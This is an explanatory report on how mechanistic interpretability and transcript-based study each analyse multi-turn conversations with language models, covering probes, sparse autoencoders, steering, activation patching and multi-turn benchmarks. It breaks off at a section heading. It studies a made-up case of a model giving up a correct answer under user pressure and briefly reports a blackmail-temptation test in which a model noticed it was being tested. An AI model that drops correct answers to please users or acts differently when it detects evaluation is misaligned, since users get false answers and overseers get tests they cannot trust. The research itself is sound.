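# Mechanistic interpretability and the behavioural study of conversations with language models: what each can establish

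## Two ways to study one conversation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to write the assistant's side of a dialogue. Researchers can study these dialogues through mechanistic interpretability, by examining the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, or through behavioural study, by examining only what the user and model wrote to each other, message by message. Long conversations matter to both groups because a model's behaviour may change between the first message and the fiftieth. For example, its character may shift, or it may give up a correct answer under pressure.

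In this report, a *session* is one conversation, from its first message to its last, held in one context. The *context* is all the text the model has as input. A *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply. The *transcript* is the text of a session that an observer can read, which is often less than the context contains.

### How a model produces a reply

Software first splits text into *tokens*, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many researchers use, has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets the computation at one position use the vectors at earlier positions. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

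Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the vector after the last layer equals the token's starting vector plus every contribution along the way, and a researcher can examine how much any one component contributed.

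A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at a given layer and token position. They differ from its *weights*, which are set during training and determine what each layer does with its input. The weights don't change during an ordinary session, whatever the user types.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities, a step known as *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the top one. The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes again on the longer input. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each depends on everything in the context, including the part of the reply generated so far.

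### What carries the past forward

Attention in these models runs only from left to right, so the activations at a position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. Later text doesn't change them. The same weights and the same tokens therefore give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If a model behaves differently at turn 20 than at turn 1, the difference must come from the tokens added in between or from random sampling. The model has no separate store in which annoyance or commitment could build up over the session.

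The *key-value cache* looks like such a store, but it only saves time and holds no extra information. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes, the software keeps some intermediate results in this cache so that it can run only the newest token through the layers instead of recomputing the whole context. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cached numbers follow by fixed operations from the residual stream. When they removed the cache and recomputed everything, six small models produced the same 30 tokens as before.

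Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, report what looks like the opposite. They ran three models on school mathematics problems with the cache on and off, in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two versions produced different text every time. This happens because the two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. In 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds far more finely, the differences in tokens disappeared. The papers agree that the procedures are mathematically equivalent but disagree on how often rounding changes a word. Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens where Qasim and colleagues generated 30, which gives small differences more chances to change a word, though length alone may not explain why one paper found different text every time and the other never did.

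*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much rounding disturbs activations by feeding identical text to three open models while varying the number format and the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together). In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size left practically all the prompt activations of two of the models identical to the last bit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the same change moved the activation vectors by about one per cent of their length or less. This small difference occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The first generated token changed in 2.1% of cases, and at the twentieth token 25% of the paired runs differed.

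Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, and checked how often their classifications differed between paired runs. During generation, they differed in 0.12–0.15% of cases where the tokens had stayed the same and in 12.9% where the tokens had diverged. Rounding matters for the study of conversations mostly because it sometimes changes a word, after which the two runs continue from different text.

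Users of a commercial service see this variation without changing any settings. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation at temperature zero to server load, because other people's requests change the batch size, which changes the order in which numbers are added. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before they answer, since an early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

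Researchers can also work backwards from activations to text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different inputs almost surely produce different activations at the last token, under standard assumptions about how developers build and train these models. They checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found no counterexamples. Their algorithm also recovered 100 short prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, using the activations at every token position.

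Activations and text are thus two descriptions of one process. In principle, each determines the other once the weights are known, but they aren't equally useful for every question. A researcher who recovers a prompt from activations knows what the model received but still has to find out how the model processed it.

The activations are therefore the same whoever wrote the tokens. A researcher can write both sides of a conversation, or take the assistant's side from another model, and feed the result to the model being studied as if it had taken part. This technique is called *replay*.

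### Where the transcript falls short of the context

A transcript may not show all the tokens in the model's context. Many products place a system prompt, a block of instructions from the developer, before the first user message. Some insert stored memories from earlier sessions. Results from a web search or another tool may also enter the context without appearing on the user's screen. If a model's behaviour seems to change suddenly at turn 6, the cause may be a document that is missing from the transcript.

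A further complication is that many current models generate a long stretch of hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that the reasoning tokens take up room in the context, although developers cannot see them, and that the system discards them between turns but keeps the visible text. Users get at most a summary, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. There are exceptions to the discarding rule. For the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning after the final answer, but to keep it while the model is waiting for a tool's result.

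If a model reasons before answering and the reasoning is removed at the next turn, the answer stays in the context but the tokens before it change, so the activations over the answer change too. Activations recorded while the model writes an answer therefore differ from those recorded when it later processes the same answer as context, and researchers should report which they collected.

Sampling also limits what a transcript can show. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones. A single session is therefore one of a very large number that the same opening could have produced, and a striking session may be rare.

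### What the two definitions cover

Barez and colleagues define both approaches in terms of a function $f_\theta$ that maps inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. Behavioural interpretability studies the model as a black box through pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$, with the inputs $x$ drawn from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability studies the same function by examining the activations and weights that produce the output. The survey also requires mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for instance by *steering*, which means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. Such work usually produces a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation.

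The behavioural definition fits an exam well. A researcher writes 1,000 questions, collects 1,000 answers and marks them. A conversation fits less comfortably. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the model's reply. The input at turn $t$ and the reply to it are then

$$x_t = (u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \ldots, u_t), \qquad r_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

where the tilde means that the reply is a random draw from the model's distribution.

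A researcher can fix the user's messages in advance, but from the second turn on, the input $x_t$ also contains the model's own earlier replies. Two models that receive the same four user messages will usually have different inputs by turn 2, so a difference between them at turn 4 may reflect how each handles pressure or only what each wrote earlier. With a live user, the inputs diverge faster because $u_2$ is a response to $r_1$.

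The pairs from one session also overlap, because $x_4$ contains $x_3$ and the reply to it. An unlucky sample at turn 2 therefore remains in every later input, and a hundred turns from one session are much weaker evidence than one turn from each of a hundred sessions. A researcher can cut a session into input-output pairs that each satisfy the survey's definition, but questions about change during a conversation depend on the order of the turns, which is lost when the pairs are pooled. The natural unit for those questions is the whole session, preferably many sessions from the same starting point. Mechanistic interpretability, as defined, studies the same function, so it also has to deal with a growing input that the model has partly written.

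### Four turns about the number 91

In an invented session, a user asks a model that does no hidden reasoning whether 91 is prime. The model replies that it is not, since 7 times 13 is 91. In the second turn the user objects that this sounds wrong, and the model repeats the answer and the factors. In the third the user says that a mathematics teacher has confirmed that 91 is prime, and the model apologises for any confusion but still says no. In the fourth the user, now irritated, asks for a plain yes or no, still without offering an argument, and the model replies that yes, 91 is prime.

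The table shows what each kind of researcher might record. The session and the percentages are made up. Each percentage is the probability that the model affirms in its reply that 91 is prime.

| Turn | From the transcript | From inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer with a reason; no pressure yet | 1% |
| 2 | Correct answer; bare disagreement from the user | 4%; some attention from the reply to the objection |
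| 3 | Correct answer with an apology; appeal to an authority | 35%; strong attention to the words about the teacher |
| 4 | Wrong answer; repeated demand, no new argument | 80%; little attention to the factors 7 and 13 |

The behavioural researcher would also record the model version, the temperature and whatever is known of the system prompt. The next step would be to run the same four user messages a few hundred times and count how many sessions end in the wrong answer and at which turn the answer changes. The mechanistic researcher would save the complete token sequence and, for the last position before each reply, the residual stream at several layers. She would look for changes only at the new positions, because the activations over the first turn are the same at turn 4 as at the start. Then she would intervene, for example by replacing the activations over the words about the teacher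 with activations from a neutral sentence, to see whether the correct answer returns.

At turn 3 the transcript shows a "no" much like the one at turn 1, but the probability of a "yes" has risen from 1% to 35%. The behavioural researcher can estimate this probability without looking inside the model. If she keeps the conversation fixed up to the third user message and samples 100 replies at temperature 1, which draws them according to the model's own probabilities, about 35 will say that 91 is prime. Restarting a conversation from a chosen point like this is called branching. She can also delete the sentence about the teacher, sample again and see how much the share of "yes" replies falls.

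She cannot directly observe what the network computes about 91 while it produces the word "yes", however many replies she collects. Suppose the mechanistic researcher has a probe for whether a number is prime, and it still classifies 91 as not prime at turn 4, even though the model's reply has changed. Whether the model has changed its mind or is only going along with the user depends on what the probe measures and on what we mean by a model's mind.

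## What evidence from inside the model can establish

A probe that still classifies 91 as not prime at turn 4 shows that the activations contain information about the number. That information may have no influence on the reply, so the probe result doesn't show that the model is only humouring the user. To find out whether the information affects the reply, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the reply changes too.

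The more a claim asserts about causes, the more demanding its test. For the session about 91, the claims might run from weakest to strongest like this:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about whether 91 is prime | Train a probe and check it on numbers it has not seen |
| A particular direction in the activations affects the answer | Add, remove or swap that direction, and compare with an equally large change in some other direction |
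| The remark about the teacher affects the answer through particular activations | Replace those activations with ones from a session without the remark |
| A set of connected components computes the answer | Change each part and check that the later parts respond as predicted |

### Reading a property with a probe

To build the probe, a researcher would collect a few thousand sentences that mention a number and label each number as prime or not. She runs the model over them and saves the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the number. Then she fits a classifier to the saved vectors, usually a linear one:

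$$P(\text{prime} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a direction found by fitting, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, she tests the probe on numbers she left out of the training set.

A high score means that a linear classifier can extract something correlated with primality from that layer, but it may be a simpler property. Most small composite numbers are even or end in 5, so a probe that detects only the last digit would do quite well, though it would misclassify 91 as prime. Researchers also train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, it is probably memorising examples.

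Research on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in this period looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of earlier networks. Their results showed what information was present, but not whether or how the networks used it.

A low probe score is also hard to interpret. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. One baseline, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model's activations at the last input token, reached at most 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), where guessing gives 50%. A classifier based on the model's confidence signals during its reasoning reached 69% (±10 points). The probe's score alone doesn't show whether the activations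 at that token contain little information about robustness or whether the information is there in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

### Finding features without labels

A probe only finds what the researcher thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

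$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0 \text{ and mostly zero}$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $a_i$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and usually also the total size of the $a_i$, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers treat each direction as a *feature*, a pattern they take to stand for a concept, and typically name it after the texts on which it is most active. By mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

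The main objection is that the same activations can be decomposed in more than one way. One dictionary may have a single feature for arithmetic, while another has separate features for addition and multiplication and reconstructs the activations about equally well. Barez and colleagues list this splitting as a failure mode of SAEs, along with features that change when training starts from different random values. A statement such as "the model has a feature for flattery" is therefore partly about the SAE.

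Defenders of the method can reply, I think correctly, that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as predicted, the researcher has learned something about the model, whichever dictionary suggested the feature. This doesn't help with claims about absence, however. If an SAE has no feature for flattery, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent flattery.

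### Changing a direction

Suppose a probe or an SAE has supplied a direction $v$ of length 1. To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream. To *ablate* the direction, she removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. Such a result shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way, because a large enough push may produce activations that never occur in normal use. This is why the comparison with an equally large change in another direction matters.

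A more careful version of this experiment comes from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a Claude model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from the question of how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would shift the stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. They averaged the answer over 1,000 texts:

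$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are token positions. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. The method also assigns every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The authors call the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for (typically up to 25) the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

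The main causal test used 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. One asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone. With $V$ as the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the two words, and $V^{+}$ as its pseudoinverse, which reads off how much of each is present, the swap is

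$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all the prompts, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some "6", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, as one would expect if the model computes the answer from that concept.

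They also built a separate representation of each intermediate by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10–15% of the representation's variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. So most of what an averaged representation of this kind captures may contribute little to the model's answer.

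Another of their experiments distinguishes more directly between what can be read inside the model and what the model uses. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, together with different tasks, and swapped the name of the language inside the model for another. The swap changed the model's answers when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, so that García Márquez became Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so the readings could not be used to tell which answers depended on it.

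Failed swaps are less informative than successful ones. In another 192 trials, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them, and the authors leave both possibilities open. The lens also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token, so on a transcript about blackmail it returns the fragment "black".

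Interventions can also correct a feature's label. One SAE feature in the same paper was most active on passages about neutron capture, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, which suggests a label like "technical writing". But its top words in the lens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoax papers. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the model remarked that the scenario was a test in 28 of 50 runs, but in only 10 of 50 when the feature was suppressed, a drop that the label "technical writing" would not have predicted.

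For the session about 91, a researcher could swap the directions for "prime" and "composite" at turn 1 and again at turn 4. If the swap changes the probability of a "yes" a lot at turn 1 but hardly at all at turn 4, the later reply no longer depends much on those directions. That would be consistent with the model going along with the user. She would still want to show that the directions affect something else at turn 4, such as an answer about the factors of 91. Otherwise, the directions may no longer represent "prime" and "composite" by then, as a later section discusses.

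### Locating an effect by patching

*Activation patching* requires only two runs of the model that differ in one respect, whereas steering requires the researcher to have a direction already. The researcher copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, lets the model continue, and measures how much the output changes.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two sessions about the number 91 are identical except for the user's third message. In the first, that message contains the claim about the mathematics teacher. In the second, it contains an irrelevant remark about the teacher with the same number of tokens. The researcher replays both sessions with the same assistant replies and stops just before the model answers the fourth message. Her measure is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", where a score is the logarithm of the unscaled probability.

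The measure is +1.4 in the session with the teacher's claim, which corresponds to an 80% chance of "yes" if those are the only two options. In the other session it is −2.2, or about 10%. The gap to explain is therefore 3.6. She now copies activations from the second session into the first and calculates

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{1.4 - m_{\text{patched}}}{1.4 - (-2.2)}$$

where $m_{\text{patched}}$ is the measure after copying. A share of 100% means that the answer is as safe as if the teacher's claim had never been there.

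| Activations copied (invented data) | Layer | Measure afterwards | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's third message | 14 of 32 | −1.0 | 67% |
| The assistant's reply to it | 14 of 32 | +1.0 | 11% |
| The last position before the answer | 14 of 32 | +1.3 | 3% |
| The last position before the answer | 26 of 32 | −1.9 | 92% |

At layer 14, most of the claim's effect still runs through the positions of the message. By layer 26, nearly all of it has reached the last position, where the model computes its next word. Attention in the layers between must have moved it there, so the researcher would next look at individual *attention heads*, the units within the attention part that each read from selected earlier positions.

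In such an experiment, copying the whole message before the first layer always restores 100% of the effect, because it amounts to changing the words. Copying the last position after the final layer does too, because it amounts to copying the answer. Since both results are guaranteed, the useful information comes from copying at points in between. The shares restored at different points don't have to add up to 100%, because the same effect can pass through several places in turn.

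The direction of copying also matters. Suppose two places each contain enough of the teacher's claim to sway the answer. If the researcher copied only one of them from the second session into the first, the answer would barely change, and she might wrongly dismiss that place. But copying either one from the first session into the second would change the answer, so testing both directions is worthwhile.

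This comparison can't isolate the effect of the teacher's authority, because an irrelevant remark not only lacks that authority but also doesn't contradict the model. To isolate it, the second session would need a user who makes the same claim without citing anyone.

Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of patching on Opus 4.5 with the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. For each intermediate value, they computed the average difference in activations between prompts with that value and prompts with a different one, then added this difference at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing the 42 did so at around 79%. Changing the final 49 altered the answer only in the last few layers. The numbers reach the top of the lens at the same depths, so two quite different methods place each step of the calculation in the same part of the model.

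Researchers can also remove whole components. In an experiment from the same paper, they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model named the concept in 54% of cases, but in only 9% after they switched off the 1% of attention heads that seemed most specialised in passing J-space content between positions. Switching off equally many randomly chosen heads at similar layers did not lower the rate. This comparison makes the result convincing, because removing parts of a network often damages performance for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis being tested.

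### From components to a circuit

Patching shows where in the model an effect passes. A circuit should explain how the model gets from input to output, so it has to include what each part does and how the parts connect. In early work on language models, in 2022 and 2023, researchers found circuits for narrow tasks by hand. One well-known example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what came after it.

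*Attribution graphs* make the search less manual. The researcher first trains a substitute for the model's MLPs. It is similar to an SAE, and its sparse features approximate what the MLPs compute. She runs one prompt and records which features are active at each position. With the attention patterns held fixed, she calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. She discards the tiny contributions, which are the majority, and groups similar features. The result is a diagram of the proposed computation for that prompt, with error nodes for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Because the diagram describes the substitute, she then has to test it by changing the features in the original model.

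*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas came between the features for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. In another case, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line that would end with that word. Most of the prompts were only tens of words long. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were the successes.

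Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler kind of graph from the lens directions and tested it on the same sum, this time with Sonnet 4.5. The graph contained nodes for 21, for 42 and, less expectedly, for "doubled". Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Replacing the 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely (63 + 7), while replacing the 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of inserting 63 depended on where in the calculation it went, which is good evidence that later steps operate on these values.

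But the graph is incomplete. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the output passed through parts of the activations that the lens can't label.

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only explanation of the model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions, which let them list and check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different places. They call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

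It is unclear how much this matters for large models, because nobody can list every candidate circuit in one. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response, accepting an explanation if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets researchers control it, whether or not it is the only one. That seems enough for many purposes. In the session about 91, the teacher's claim might weaken the representation of the factors in one candidate circuit and strengthen a general tendency to agree in another. Both circuits could explain the fourth turn, but they predict different results when a user pushes just as hard against an answer that doesn't involve factors, such as the capital of France. A researcher can test that without working out every detail of the circuit.

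Under the pragmatic standard, if two circuits fit equally well and only one of them involves, say, an intention to please the user, the fit is no evidence for the intention. Štefánik and colleagues add that much of the work in the field still consists of case studies that are hard to compare or generalise. For example, a circuit found on one prompt about 91 might not be the one the model uses for 87.

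### Whole sessions and closed models

Nearly all these experiments concern a single prompt, often a single sentence. The computation needed for attribution grows quickly with the length of the text. If the number of active features per token stays about the same, a conversation of 3,000 tokens has 100 times as many features to consider as a prompt of 30 tokens, and about 10,000 times as many possible connections. Reading the result is also slow. In its summary of the 2025 work, Anthropic estimated that this took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

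Attribution graphs of this kind are limited for studying conversations because they hold the attention patterns fixed. They can trace what the model took from the teacher's claim, but they don't explain why it attended to that claim more than to its own correct answer two turns earlier. That may be the main question in a study of how models respond to pressure.

Researchers can avoid analysing everything by using transcripts to find the turn at which behaviour changes and patching only there, or by first scanning the whole session with a method that needs little compute. The Jacobian lens needs just one matrix multiplication per layer for each activation, and Gurnee and colleagues applied a score based on it to about 94,000 positions in auditing transcripts.

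The same paper includes a small experiment on longer conversations. The authors replayed to Sonnet 4.5 12 sessions that another model had produced, in which the assistant's character gradually moves away from Claude's usual one. The sessions were roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens. They did not do so when the model was acting as ordinary Claude, or when the same sessions were replayed to the version of the model from before its training as an assistant.

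The paper reports this result as a share of all such tokens pooled and doesn't track the words from turn to turn, so it can't show whether the signal grows over the session or appears before the character visibly changes. Because another model wrote the replies, the signal may also partly mark text that Sonnet 4.5 would not have written, rather than a change in Sonnet 4.5 itself.

Most researchers would find it difficult to check this on the same model, because the lens requires access to Claude's weights and activations, which Anthropic has and outsiders don't. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and the prompts from their main experiments, so anyone can try the lens on open models. That tests whether the method works on other models, though they may not organise their computations as Claude does. To find out what happened in a particular conversation with a closed model, outside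 researchers generally have to work from the transcript and any further conversations the service allows.

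## What evidence from transcripts can establish

A single transcript can establish that a model is capable of a behaviour in a particular context. If a model tells a user that 91 is prime, for example, the claim that it would never do so is false. With a few hundred sessions, a researcher can also estimate how often the behaviour occurs and in which kinds of session it is more common. To find out which earlier words cause it, she has to change those words and see whether the behaviour changes. She can do all of this without access to the model's internals.

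### Rates and upper bounds

Suppose the researcher runs 200 separate sessions with the four messages about 91, and 40 sessions end in the wrong answer. Her estimate of the error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

If she sees no wrong answers at all, the true rate may still be above zero. A behaviour with rate $p$ fails to appear in $n$ independent sessions with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

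$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean sessions she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A service with a million such sessions a day could then still produce up to 1,000 bad ones daily.

The bound requires independent sessions, so 3,000 turns from 30 long conversations don't count as 3,000 sessions. It also covers only the kind of session she sampled, so clean results from short English conversations about arithmetic give no bound for long conversations about medicine.

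Comparing different kinds of session can mislead. In ordinary chat logs, wrong answers might be more common when the user cites a teacher. That could be because the teacher's authority sways the model, or because people cite teachers mostly when the question is hard.

### Forking a session

Forking separates these explanations. The researcher branches the conversation, as described earlier, but changes one message in one of the branches and compares the rates. Here are invented results for the third user message about 91, with 200 replies to each version:

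| Third user message | Replies that call 91 prime | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher has confirmed that 91 is prime | 70 | 35% |
| The same claim, without a source | 24 | 12% |
| An irrelevant remark about the teacher | 6 | 3% |

The interval for the difference between two versions $A$ and $B$ is

$$\hat p_A - \hat p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{200} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{200}}$$

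Citing the teacher adds 23 points compared with the bare claim (interval 15 to 31), and the bare claim adds 9 points compared with the irrelevant remark (interval 4 to 14). Both are causal effects, because the weights and all the other tokens are the same in each version. Forking is like activation patching, except that it changes words instead of activations. It shows that the teacher's authority matters, but not which layers or components produce the effect.

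These 600 replies all come from one conversation. Testing a general claim about authority requires many conversations, with different questions and different authorities, and 20 continuations from each of 50 would be more informative than 1,000 from one. Following the effect over later turns is harder, because the researcher must decide what the user says next. If she keeps the original messages, they may no longer fit the model's new replies. If another model plays the user, its tendencies also affect the results.

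### One task spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) compared whole conversations rather than single messages. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into *shards*, short messages that together contain the same information. One school mathematics problem asks how much profit a man makes if he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. In the sharded version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

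The six tasks had 90 to 120 instructions each. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever suited the conversation. It also detected when a reply contained an answer and extracted that answer for scoring. A manual check of several hundred conversations found errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

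They tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition at temperature 1, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. A control condition put all the shards into one message as a list, to check that splitting the instruction had not lost information. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

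| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived over several turns, by 39% on average. When the same reworded pieces of information came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The 39% is an average of the relative losses on each task, so a fall from 26.5 to 13.3 counts as much as one from 93 to 46. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of about 28% and so not equivalent to the 39% average.

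The scoring favoured the longer conversations, because the model could answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt. Reasoning models lost about as much as the others. Repeating all the earlier shards at every turn recovered only some of the loss.

Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts. With $S$ as the ten scores for one instruction, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

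$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded conversations, a good run and a bad run on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The authors conclude that the models mostly become less reliable rather than less able. At a temperature of zero, unreliability in the sharded conversations was still about 30 points.

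This division depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks score an answer as either 0 or 100. With ten runs and the usual method of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two to eight of them gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A drop from eight successes to two would leave both numbers unchanged, although most people would call that a loss of ability. The average score would fall from 80 to 20.

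*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) raises a different objection, that Laban and colleagues revealed the shards in random order, which can make a task incoherent, for instance by changing a variable before defining it. According to the published version of their study, however, the simulated user picks the shard that fits. An awkward order may still explain some failures, but probably not most of a loss this large.

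Newer models still show the effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues reported absolute losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. They scored only the final answer and used temperature zero, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, so the change of method made a bigger difference than switching from GPT-4o to Luna.

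Developers can probably reduce the loss further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) presents evidence that training on a model's own single-turn behaviour can largely close the gap for tasks of this kind.

### Which earlier replies matter

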